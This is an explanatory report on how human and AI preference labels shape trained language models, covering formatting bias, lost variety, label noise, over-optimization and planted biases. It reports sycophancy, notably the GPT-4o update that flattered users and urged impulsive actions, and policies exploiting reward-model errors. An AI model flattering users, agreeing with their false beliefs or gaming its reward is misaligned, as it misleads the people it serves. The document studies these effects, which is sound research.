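The best-known case of a model becoming too flattering is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. In a short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed this to putting too much weight on short-term feedback.

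OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller explanation. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

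OpenAI's checks before release mostly missed the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model because of the positive user results.

The update doesn't show that human feedback produces flattery and AI feedback wouldn't. The new signal came from people, but the update changed several things at once, and OpenAI doesn't say whether people or a model supplied the primary signal. OpenAI also doesn't compare the update with a version trained on an AI judge's approval instead of users' clicks.

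A thumbs-up also differs from a preference label. A user gives it to a single answer, perhaps one about their own life, while an annotator usually compares two answers and has less reason to enjoy the flattery. The episode is better evidence that approval from the people a model flatters is a poor safeguard, because the trial users' reactions had the same weakness as the clicks that helped train the model.

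In April 2025, Meta publicly released Llama 4 Maverick while an experimental version with a different tone competed for votes on Chatbot Arena. Findeis and colleagues compared the two versions' answers to the same prompts. The Arena version was more enthusiastic in nearly every pair (a strength of 0.95), used more bold and italics (0.96) and was less formal (−0.37). The researchers had no information about how Meta trained either version, so they couldn't trace the tone to any set of labels. The difference is consistent with a developer adapting a model to please voters.

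### How formatting preferences reach the policy

Preference training can change the layout of an answer without changing most of its content. Lambert's textbook shows two versions of Tülu 3 70B answering the same question. The version without preference training wrote four paragraphs of plain prose. The version trained with DPO wrote a short introduction, numbered points with bold headings, and lists of applications and challenges. This formatting appeared even though the DPO method controlled for length. Lambert doesn't say who supplied the labels.

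Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, traced formatting preferences from labels to trained models. In existing datasets, both people and GPT-4 tended to prefer answers with bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger, and only GPT-4 favored emoji and links. The human and GPT-4 labels came from different datasets, so some of the difference may come from the answers being judged, but it is consistent with the MultiPref results.

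To isolate the effect of formatting, the researchers took answers with a formatting feature, removed it, and had judges and reward models choose between the two versions, using 200 pairs for each feature. A judge with no preference would choose the formatted version 50% of the time.

| Judge or reward model | Bold | Lists | Emoji | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% |
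| Skywork-Critic 8B | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% |
| FsfairX 8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% |
| ArmoRM 8B | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% |

All four AI judges strongly favored bold text, but their preference for emoji ranged from 15% to 97%. How often a policy uses emoji could therefore depend on which AI judge the developer chose. Zhang and colleagues didn't run this test with people.

A small fraction of labels is enough to give a reward model a formatting preference. The researchers removed every UltraFeedback pair that contained bold text or lists and trained a reward model on the rest. It chose the version with lists 51% of the time and the version with bold text 57.5% of the time. They then added pairs in which the two answers differed only in formatting, with the formatted one labeled as preferred. When these made up 0.7% of the data, the model chose lists 77.5% of the time,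 and in a separate run with bold text it chose bold 88% of the time. The effect was probably this large partly because only formatting could explain the labels on the added pairs, and the filtered data contained no counterexamples.

Policies picked up these preferences too. Llama 3 8B already used a lot of bold text and lists, and DPO increased its use of both, even when the reward model was trained only on unformatted pairs. In another experiment, which started from a version with less formatting, PPO and repeated rounds of DPO each added more formatting than a single round of DPO did. Both methods keep scoring the policy's newest answers, so training has more chances to reward added formatting.

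None of these policies learned from human labels, so the experiments don't measure a difference between label sources. But if real labels work the way the planted labels did, AI labels should lead to somewhat heavier formatting than human labels, because AI judges prefer it slightly more than human judges do. Developers can remove most of this preference. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model that scored formatting separately from quality, which reduced its preference for bold text from 89% to 54.5% and left its accuracy on other comparisons about the same or better.

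### Three kinds of variety

Variety within a prompt is how much a model's answers differ when it answers the same question many times. One way to measure it is to convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and average the distances between them. For k answers with embeddings e₁ to eₖ, that is

$$V = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left[1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\right]$$

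The result is zero if every answer means the same thing.

Variety across prompts means that answers to different questions differ in wording and structure. Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences each answer shares with the others in a collection, so a higher score means more repetition.

Variety across models is how much their answers differ from one another. Perplexity is a rough measure of it, based on how poorly one model predicts another's text. A perplexity of 2 means the predicting model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely next words.

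Answers can vary within a prompt, across prompts, or across models, and one kind of variety can exist without the others. A model that tells the same joke every time a user asks for one has no variety within that prompt, even if its answers to other prompts are all different. If five developers' models each repeat a different joke, there is still variety across models.

*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) used such measures to compare answers that people and models wrote to the same questions. On a scale based on Self-BLEU, where 100 would mean no overlap, the human answers scored 89.2 and the models' answers averaged 79.6. The average distance in meaning was 0.97 for people and 0.95 for models, so the models were less varied than people mainly in their wording. Llama 3.1 8B had a median perplexity of 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on answers from other models of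 similar size, and 7.04 on human answers. By this measure, models write much more like each other than like people, although the human answers were about a third as long, which may make them harder to predict.

Tone may also be converging across models. Findeis and colleagues compared Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini models released over about a year and found that the three families had become more similar in how much they complimented the user. They still differed noticeably in their use of bold and italics.

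Preference training seems to be one reason models' answers become less varied. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained with RLHF handled unfamiliar prompts better than models trained only on example answers, but produced less varied outputs. *One Fish, Two Fish, but Not the Whole Sea* (Murthy and colleagues, 2024) argues that alignment training reduces the diversity of models' concepts. The size of the loss depends on what researchers measure. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates the variety of a model's next-word predictions from the variety of its finished answers, and reports that fine-tuning on examples and training on rewards affect the two differently.

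Developers can recover some variety by changing the training method. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a version of RLHF designed to keep outputs diverse. On Reddit summaries, it raised diversity scores over ordinary PPO by an average of 18.3% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 14.4% for one with 3 billion. It also produced more varied answers than PPO on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled, so the loss of variety isn't confined to one kind of dataset.

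### Stock phrases and less fluent summaries

In Google's summarization experiment, Lee and colleagues noticed some repetition across prompts in the policy trained on AI labels. Several of its summaries ended with "How do I get over this?", although the posters had neither asked nor implied that question. It was also sometimes less fluent than the policy trained on human labels. In their three examples, its summaries contain run-on sentences, while the human-label policy's summaries of the same posts read better.

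The AI judge's instructions may have encouraged the stock question. The detailed prompt for summaries counted matching the post's purpose as part of good coverage, and gave asking for advice as an example of a purpose. A summary could appear to match that purpose just by ending with a generic question. The prompt also ranked being understandable above being grammatical. But the prompt resembled the instructions that human annotators usually get, so its wording may not explain why the two policies differed.

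The pattern itself may not be real. Lee and colleagues picked it out by reading summaries, and their small blind test didn't confirm it.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a similar verbal habit to the model's training. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. One cause was a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. On 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. As these words became more common during training in answers with the Nerdy personality, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. OpenAI thinks the habit spread further when it reused the model's own outputs as training examples.

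The goblin example shows that rewarding a style in one setting can make answers more alike in others. It isn't evidence about how human and AI labels differ, because OpenAI doesn't say whether people or an AI judge supplied the Nerdy signal.

### Does one AI judge narrow answers more than many people?

AI labels may make a model's answers less varied than human labels do, because an AI judge given one prompt has more uniform preferences than a crowd of raters. Whether they do depends on how far the raters' differing preferences cancel out and on how strongly training optimizes for the preferred answers.

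The exact solution to the training objective multiplies the base policy's probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the base policy writes a list half the time and plain prose half the time, and the two versions are otherwise equal. If the reward model learns exactly what the labels imply, the trained policy will write lists this often:

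| Labels favoring the list | Lists at β = 1 | Lists at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% |
| 90% | 90% | almost 100% |

When raters are evenly split between lists and other formats, the model keeps its mix of formats at any training strength β. Training on a judge that picks lists 90% of the time removes most of the variety even at β = 1. But training on a crowd that prefers lists only 60 to 40 removes nearly all of it at β = 10. Using many raters therefore preserves variety only if their preferences balance out or β is low.

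In MultiPref, experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo all preferred structured answers with more bold text, so strong training on any of their labels should push a policy toward that style. These preferences are averages that hide any individuals who prefer plain prose, but a single reward model also learns roughly the average. Labels from a crowd might preserve more variety where people are divided, such as on humor or fiction.

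Schaffelder and Gatt's results offer some indirect support for the idea that relying on one model narrows answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on example answers from one model, several models or people, then used the original Llama to measure the perplexity of the new versions' answers. Lower perplexity means more predictable answers. Average perplexity was 1.26 after training on one model's answers, 1.38 with several models' and 2.68 with people's, compared with 1.30 for Llama's own answers before fine-tuning.

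This is only an analogy for preference labels. Example answers train a model to copy wording from another source, whereas preference labels mostly compare answers written by the model being trained or by similar models. The single source was another copy of Llama 3.1 8B, so its answers were bound to resemble the original Llama's own. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of having one source from the effect of a model learning from itself.

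Lee and colleagues' nearly matched policies would have suited a direct test of variety, but the study measured quality, harmlessness and length instead. For such a test, training would also need to move both policies equally far from their starting model. Otherwise, a human-label policy could keep more variety simply because its noisier labels changed it less.

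## Does it matter whether labelers disagree at random or in a consistent direction?

It matters because two sets of labels can match people's choices equally often and still train policies that behave differently. The agreement rate measures how often a labeler makes mistakes, not whether those mistakes favor a particular feature. Random mistakes weaken what a policy learns, but more labels can make up for them. If the mistakes consistently favor one feature, the policy learns to produce that feature, and more labels don't help. People's labels seem to vary more at random than a single AI judge's do, but people have consistent tastes too.

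### Two labelers with the same agreement rate

Suppose every training pair has one accurate answer and one inaccurate answer. One is a list and the other is prose, and the accurate answer is the list in half of the pairs. People always prefer the accurate answer, whatever its format.

One labeler makes mistakes at random and picks the accurate answer 80% of the time, whatever its format. Another favors lists, and picks the accurate answer 95% of the time when that answer is the list but only 65% of the time when it is the prose. Both agree with people on 80% of pairs.

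The Bradley-Terry formula turns these shares into rewards. For the list-favoring labeler, the reward gap between an accurate list and inaccurate prose is ln(95/5), or 2.94, which equals the reward for accuracy plus the reward for lists. The gap between accurate prose and an inaccurate list is ln(65/35), or 0.62, which equals the reward for accuracy minus the reward for lists. Solving for the two rewards gives 1.78 for accuracy and 1.16 for lists. The base policy in this example is accurate half the time and, independently, writes lists half the time, and it is trained at β = 1.

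| | Random labeler | List-favoring labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 80% | 80% |
| Learned reward for accuracy | 1.39 | 1.78 |
| Learned reward for lists | 0 | 1.16 |
| Accurate answers after training | 80% | 86% |
| Lists after training | 50% | 76% |

The list-favoring labeler produces the more accurate policy, since the reward model can attribute many of the labeler's mistakes to lists and learn a cleaner reward for accuracy. But at β = 3 that policy would also write lists 97% of the time, compared with half the time for the random labeler's policy.

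Both reward models score the accurate answer higher in every pair, so both would predict people's choices perfectly on a test set of similar pairs. The preference for lists would show up only in pairs whose answers are equally accurate.

### What random errors cost

If a share q of labels flip at random, a preference d points from an even split shrinks to (1 − 2q)d points from even. With a quarter of labels flipped, a 60 to 40 preference becomes 55 to 45. Chance variation in the labels stays about the same, so detecting the weaker preference as reliably takes roughly 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many labels.

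| Labels flipped at random | Remaining preference | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times |

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how much label noise harms trained policies. They fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter model to write summaries or chat replies, then used a larger reward model, trained on human preferences, to label pairs of its answers. They corrupted a chosen share of the labels, trained with DPO, and used the same reward model to compare the resulting policy with the base policy.

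When less than 30% of the labels were wrong, each additional ten percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. This fits the table, where random errors do little harm at first and then a great deal. Even with 45% of the labels wrong, the trained policy still beat the base policy more than half the time.

Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of labeling error: one flipped every label with equal probability, one fell mostly on pairs with similar scores, and one added a random amount to each answer's score. At the same error rate, all three did about the same harm. None of them favors a particular feature, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a labeler consistently prefers, for example, lists. Yet their list of typical "noise" rates in preference data includes AI judges' disagreements with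 people, such as those on 22% of summary pairs in Google's study. Some of those disagreements may come from consistent preferences, which could have quite different effects.

Real labeling errors aren't spread evenly across prompts either. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that noise is common whatever the source of the labels, and that complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. This suggests dropping the uncertain pairs. Gao and colleagues found that, except when the flips were completely random, keeping only high-confidence pairs improved their policies even though it discarded more than half of the data. But they calculated confidence from the same reward model that had supplied the correct labels, and a developer with real labels has no such reference. Keeping the policy closer to the base policy did not reduce the harm from label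 noise.

### How consistent are people and AI judges?

Researchers sometimes assume that people err at random and AI judges err in a consistent direction. In a simulation in *ABC-Align* (2026), for example, human labels are the true preference plus random noise, while the AI labeler always follows a preference tilted in one fixed direction. The AlpacaFarm experiment offers some real measurements to compare with this assumption.

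Dubois and colleagues defined a labeler's variance as how often one of its labels differs from the majority of three others from the same source, so labels chosen by coin toss would have a variance of 0.5.

| Source of labels | Variance |
|---|---|
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 |
| Pool of 13 simulated labelers | 0.26 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 |
| Pool of 13, with 25% of labels flipped | 0.43 |

Before any flipping, the pool matched the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another crowdworker. One GPT-4 prompt reached 68%. So GPT-4 differed from the human majority about as often as an individual crowdworker did, but it was much more likely to give the same answer if asked again.

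Repeatability doesn't prove that GPT-4's disagreements favor any one feature. Dubois and colleagues also measured bias, meaning how often the majority of four simulated labels differed from the majority of four human labels. It was 0.33 for one of their best GPT-4 labelers and 0.38 for the pool. They defined human bias as zero, but two groups of four people would also disagree on some pairs, especially close ones. Some of the 0.33 is therefore random variation among the crowdworkers, and we can't tell how much from the study.

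The crowdworkers also had consistent tastes. They preferred the answer containing a list 69% of the time, compared with 63% for the simulated labelers. These shares imply reward gaps of 0.80 and 0.53, so training on the human labels would have produced a stronger preference for lists. The simulated labelers had a different bias, toward answers written by the model doing the labeling, and randomizing the order of the answers does not remove it.

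### Why did win rates fall under noisy labels?

Over-optimization is the stage of training at which a policy's reward keeps rising while the true quality of its answers falls. The reward model captures the labelers' preferences imperfectly, so a policy trained hard enough learns to give answers that score well because of the reward model's errors.

In AlpacaFarm, over-optimization depended on who supplied the labels. Dubois and colleagues trained policies for longer and longer, and separately let the reward model choose the best answer from more and more samples. Win rates rose and then fell with labels from humans and from the noisy pool, but kept rising with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt. A researcher who saw only the GPT-4 results would have greatly overestimated how hard it was safe to optimize.

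AlpacaFarm hypothesized that variation within and between crowdworkers makes the reward model worse, and that this partly explains the strong over-optimization with human labels. It tested this on simulated labels from either a single GPT-4 prompt or a pool of simulated annotators, each with and without random flips. Without flips, win rates kept rising as the reward model chose from more samples. Adding flips caused most of the over-optimization, which was strongest when the labels also came from the pool. Among flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, the lowest that caused over-optimization was 25%, and more flips generally made it worse.

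These tests show that random errors can cause over-optimization in a simulation, but not that they caused it in the human data, where crowdworkers' shared tastes or the limits of a small reward model could also have contributed. Researchers could test this more directly by training on the majority vote of several crowdworkers per pair, which contains less random error, and checking whether the win rate still falls.

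The steady rise under GPT-4's labels is also hard to interpret, because GPT-4 used the same prompt to label the training pairs and judge the trained policies. If a policy had learned to exploit GPT-4's biases under that prompt, its win rate would have kept rising. Human evaluators judged the PPO policy trained on these labels only at step 30, so their judgments don't show whether further training would have made it worse.

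Noise doesn't fully explain the win rates with human evaluators either. The noisy pool's policy did worst, at 43%, but the human-label policy won more often than the GPT-4-label policy (55% against 50%), even though the human labels were much less consistent. In this experiment, how well the labels matched the evaluators' preferences on average seems to have mattered more than how consistent they were.

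Over-optimization can also happen without label noise. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgment and trained much smaller reward models on its labels, with either no errors or 25% of the labels wrong. Policies could over-optimize the smaller reward models in both cases.

Their remedy was to train five reward models on the same labels with different random starting points, then use the lowest of the five scores or subtract a penalty when the scores disagreed. Using this combined score to choose the best of many samples practically eliminated over-optimization and improved the final result by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The method works because the five models make different mistakes. It should offer little protection against a labeler's consistent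 taste, since all five would learn it and agree.

### When a less accurate reward model trains a better policy

The Google study by Lee and colleagues had similarly puzzling results. Raters liked the human-label and AI-label policies equally, although the reward model trained on human labels was more accurate. In a comparison of two prompts for the AI judge, raters preferred the policy trained with the more detailed prompt 59% of the time, although that prompt produced the less accurate reward model.

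Part of that preference came from length, and adjusting for it lowers the 59% to 55%. The comparison also used only one policy per prompt, so some of the gap could be ordinary variation between training runs. The detailed prompt's labels matched human choices slightly more often, so the policies ranked in the same order as the labels, even though the reward models didn't. Lee and colleagues concluded that a reward model's accuracy is related to its usefulness but can't replace training a policy and having people evaluate it.

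The two imaginary labelers show one way this can happen, since their reward models are equally accurate on the test pairs but reward different things. A policy can also move toward kinds of answers that the test pairs hardly cover.

A reward model can also rank every answer correctly and still train a policy slowly, if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this spread with reward variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean over the policy's own answers. It proves that the minimum time needed for a given improvement is proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles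 this minimum.

One experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the policy, with several reward models and used a high-quality reward model as the true measure. A copy of the true measure with the same rankings but squeezed scores had perfect accuracy and a variance of only 0.11. Another reward model had an accuracy of just 66% on the policy's own answers but a variance of 0.63. The squeezed reward model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the training data, one imperfect reward model worked better than the true measure.

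Accuracy still mattered in longer runs, where true quality leveled off earlier with the imperfect reward models and could then fall. Razin and colleagues also normalized the scores to a common scale, so their result doesn't come simply from multiplying every reward by a constant.

This could explain the Google result if the detailed prompt, which asked the judge to reason first, produced labels that better distinguished between the summaries the policy was likely to write. Lee and colleagues didn't test that.

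### Can human errors lean the same way?

Having many human labelers helps only if their mistakes are independent. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose one way the mistakes might not be. Raters who work long periods under stress, or read a lot of distressing material, might start to prefer answers that validate a person's feelings immediately and put off practical advice. If many raters work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction.

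This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and the paper contains no data showing that the shift occurs. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, while direct evidence about people who compare model answers is limited. Whatever the cause, if 20% of labels come from raters whose preference has moved by 15 points, the overall preference moves by 3 points. An even split becomes 53 to 47, a reward gap of 0.12. For comparison, AlpacaFarm's simulated labelers and crowdworkers differed by about 0.09 in how much they rewarded the longer answer.

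Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove this shift. Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If n raters work in one group and their judgments have a correlation of ρ, a standard formula from survey statistics divides the number of independent raters by

$$1+(n-1)\rho$$

If 1,000 raters fall into groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters (1,000 divided by 20.9). Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers as an illustration, and nobody has measured the correlation among people who label preferences for language models.

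AlpacaFarm simulated 13 labelers with different prompts, running five on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003. Most of the variation between the labelers came from the choice of model. Rewriting a prompt many times may therefore add less independent judgment than switching to another model.

Ordinary checks can miss a consistent shift in human or AI labels. Developers usually test a reward model on labels they held back from training. If those labels come from the same raters or the same AI judge as the training labels, they contain the same shift, and a reward model that has learned it will score better on the test than one that hasn't.

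## Can training turn a small difference in labels into a large difference in behavior?

In theory, two labelers who differ by three percentage points in how often they favor a feature can produce policies that differ by almost 40 points in how often they show it. The gap depends on how strongly training optimizes for reward, how common the feature already is in the base policy's answers, and whether the labelers lean the same way. An experiment with planted biases produced this kind of growth in a real model. But no one seems to have measured it between human and AI labels, and the two policies that Lee and colleagues trained at Google were much alike.

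### The exact solution to the training objective

For each prompt, exactly one policy does best on the training objective, which weighs reward against distance from the base policy:

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to one.

The proof is short. Taking the logarithm of the formula and solving for the reward gives

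$$r(y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\beta(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)} + \ln Z\right]$$

Now take any policy π, average this reward over its answers, and subtract its penalty, which is 1/β times the average of ln(π/π_base). The base policy cancels out, leaving

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$$

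The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π_β and positive otherwise, so π_β is the best policy.

For any two answers A and B, Z cancels and the formula becomes a statement about odds:

$$\frac{\pi_\beta(A)}{\pi_\beta(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(B)}\times e^{\beta\,[r(A)-r(B)]}$$

If labelers choose A with probability p, training with the Bradley-Terry reward gap multiplies the odds of A by p/(1−p) raised to the power β. A 55 to 45 preference multiplies the odds by 1.22 at β = 1, by 7.4 at β = 10 and by 55 at β = 20. Because β is an exponent, small differences between labelers can grow quickly as β increases.

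Real training only approximates this solution. Shapira and colleagues note that algorithms such as PPO should come close to it if they run near convergence on a flexible enough model, but developers have limited computing power, and reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons.

### A three-point difference, worked through

Suppose 20% of the base policy's answers have some feature, such as a closing question, and that answers with and without it otherwise earn the same reward. People prefer the answer with the feature 52% of the time and an AI judge prefers it 55% of the time, so the reward gaps are 0.08 and 0.20. The exact solution gives these shares of answers with the feature:

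| Optimization strength β | Human-label policy | AI-label policy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 23% | 2 points |
| 10 | 36% | 65% | 29 points |
| 20 | 55% | 93% | 38 points |
| 50 | 93% | nearly 100% | 7 points |

At β = 1 the policies differ by less than the labelers do, so training does not amplify the difference. The gap between the policies passes three points at a β of about 1.4 and peaks at about 39 points near β = 17. It then shrinks, because the AI-label policy is already near its maximum while the human-label policy is still rising.

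At β = 50, nearly every answer from both policies has a feature that people only barely preferred, so training can amplify a small preference in human labels too. Because the two policies behave alike at β = 1 and at β = 50, someone who compared them only at one of those values could conclude that the labels hardly mattered.

The gap doesn't close as β rises if the labelers lean in opposite directions. If people choose the answer with the feature 48% of the time and the judge chooses it 52% of the time, then at β = 20 the policy trained on human labels shows the feature in 5% of answers and the policy trained on the judge's labels shows it in 55%. At β = 50, the figures are less than 1% and 93%. Disagreement about whether a feature is good can therefore affect behavior more than disagreement about how good it is.

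Published settings fall in this range. Lee and colleagues used a setting that corresponds to a β of 19, and AlpacaFarm's setting for human labels corresponds to 50. However, different reward scales and early stopping could make the effective strength much lower.

### Which behaviors training changes

The example assumed that only one feature affects the reward. Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result for any measurable behavior. Let g(y) be a measurement of an answer, such as its length, or 1 if it agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The average of g changes by

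$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(g,\;e^{\beta r}\right)$$

This follows from the formula for the trained policy. The trained policy's average of g is the base policy's average of g × e^(βr), divided by Z, the base policy's average of e^(βr). A behavior becomes more common if the base policy's answers that show it tend to get larger multipliers than its other answers.

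For a yes-or-no behavior, let q be the share of base answers that show it. Let M₁ be the average of e^(βr) among those answers and M₀ the average among the rest. Then

$$\text{new share} - q = \frac{q\,(1-q)\,(M_1-M_0)}{Z}$$

The factor q(1 − q) is largest when the base policy shows the behavior half the time, and almost zero when it shows the behavior almost never or almost always. With the AI judge's 55% preference and β = 10, a behavior that appears in 50% of base answers rises to 88%, and one that appears in 20% rises to 65%. A behavior that starts at 0.1% rises only to 0.7%, and one that starts at 99% rises by less than one percentage point.

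Shapira and colleagues conclude that training has almost no sycophancy (agreement with a user's mistaken belief) to amplify if the base policy is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user thinks. But rarity gives only partial protection. At β = 50, the exact solution raises the behavior that started at 0.1% to 96%. Real training would probably not get that far, since it can only reinforce a behavior that appears in the answers it scores.

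### Why light and heavy training can point in different directions

When β is small, e^(βr) is approximately 1 + βr, and the change in a yes-or-no behavior is approximately

$$\beta\,q\,(1-q)\,(\bar r_1-\bar r_0)$$

where r̄₁ and r̄₀ are the mean rewards of base answers with and without the behavior. Under light training, then, a behavior becomes more common if answers that show it have the higher mean reward. For the AI judge in the example, the approximation gives a rise of 3.2 points at β = 1, close to the exact 3.4.

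Under heavier training, a few answers with very high rewards can matter more than the mean reward. Shapira and colleagues construct a case where this reverses the direction of the change. For example, suppose a base policy agrees with a user's mistake half the time, and every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1. Of the answers that correct the user, 95% earn 0 and 5% earn 5, for a mean of 0.25. At a training strength of β = 0.25, agreement rises to 53% because it has the higher mean reward. At β = 1 it falls to 25%, and at β = 2 to less than 1%, because the few corrections that earn 5 now outweigh the agreeing answers. A short trial run can therefore give the wrong idea of what a longer run will do.

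The share of comparisons that agreeing answers win can also mislead about the effect of training. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the labelers' preferences exactly, the mean reward of agreeing answers minus that of corrections equals the average of ln(p/(1−p)) over pairs of one agreeing answer and one correction, where p is the probability that the agreeing answer wins. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but their mean reward is about 0.09 lower than that of corrections, so light training would make agreement rarer. Any other single percentage used to compare labelers, such as how often people and AI judges choose the longer answer, can mislead in the same way.

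### Picking the best of several answers

When a developer skips further training and keeps the highest-scoring of N sampled answers, N does the job of β. Shapira and colleagues prove that the average of g then changes by

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(g,\;U^{N-1}\right)$$

where U is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. As N grows, only answers near the top of the ranking have much weight.

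Best-of-N sampling depends only on how the answers rank, so the size of a reward gap can have no effect. In the worked example, any answer with the feature outranks any answer without it, whether the gap is 0.08 or 0.20. The best of N answers therefore has the feature unless all N samples lack it, which gives a probability of 1 − 0.8^N, or 59% for N = 4 and 97% for N = 16. These rates are the same under either labeler, so a 52% preference and a 55% preference lead to identical behavior.

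Real answers differ in many other ways, so a stronger preference for one feature would still change some of the choices. Even so, this may partly explain why AlpacaFarm's reward models picked answers of nearly the same length whether they were trained on human or simulated preferences.

### Amplification of a planted bias

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) has the clearest measurement of amplification. The researchers took pairs of answers from UltraFeedback and signed each answer with a first name that suggests a woman or a man, and a white or a black person. Sixty simulated annotators then voted on the pairs, based partly on the quality of the answers and partly on a bias toward certain names. The bias averaged about 1.0 in log-odds. An annotator with that bias would pick the favored name 73% of the time when two answers were equally good.

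Before training, the policy used both kinds of name equally often. After DPO, it used the favored kind with probability 0.96. Unbiased annotators would have split evenly between equally good answers, so the labels were about 23 points from even, and the behavior ended up 46 points from even. The closed form gives 96% at a β of only about 3, but this comparison is rough because the annotators' biases varied.

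Ferrara and colleagues also propose a fix. During training, they estimate one extra number for each annotator, which measures how much that annotator favors the feature regardless of quality. The policy then learns less from votes that the annotator's bias would predict. This removed 81% to 95% of the shift in the planted experiment. On MultiPref, where the annotators were real people, it removed about half of the length increase that DPO caused. The results held for models with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, with no loss in judged quality.

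The developer has to identify the feature before correcting for it. When Ferrara and colleagues corrected for only one of the two planted biases, the policy kept the other and part of the first.

More data can't distinguish a bias that all annotators share from a real difference in quality. If every annotator favors lists by 1.0 in log-odds, their votes look exactly the same as if lists really were better by 1.0. Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes show how annotators' biases differ from one another, but not the level they all share. They choose that level themselves, normally by keeping the feature as common as it was in the base policy. The same problem should arise with an AI judge, whose labels can't show whether its preference for formatting is a bias or good judgment.

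Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have an untested hypothesis that raters' working conditions affect their labels, and they expect policy training to amplify the effect. By similar arithmetic, if working conditions shifted an even split in the labels to 53 to 47, a policy that showed the favored trait in half its answers before training would show it in about 77% after training at β = 10.

### Agreement with a user's false beliefs

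Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on sycophancy, using three public reward models trained on human comparisons. The models were DeBERTa-v3 (about 0.4 billion parameters), an OpenLLaMA model (3 billion), and Beaver (7 billion). Most of the questions came from the TriviaQA and TruthfulQA datasets.

The researchers introduced mistaken beliefs in two ways. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted being unsure, for example by guessing that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer by asking whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. The reward models scored all 128.

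The corrections had a higher mean reward than the agreeing answers on most prompts, but the reverse was true on roughly 30% to 40%. That share was similar across the three reward models and the question sets, and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer.

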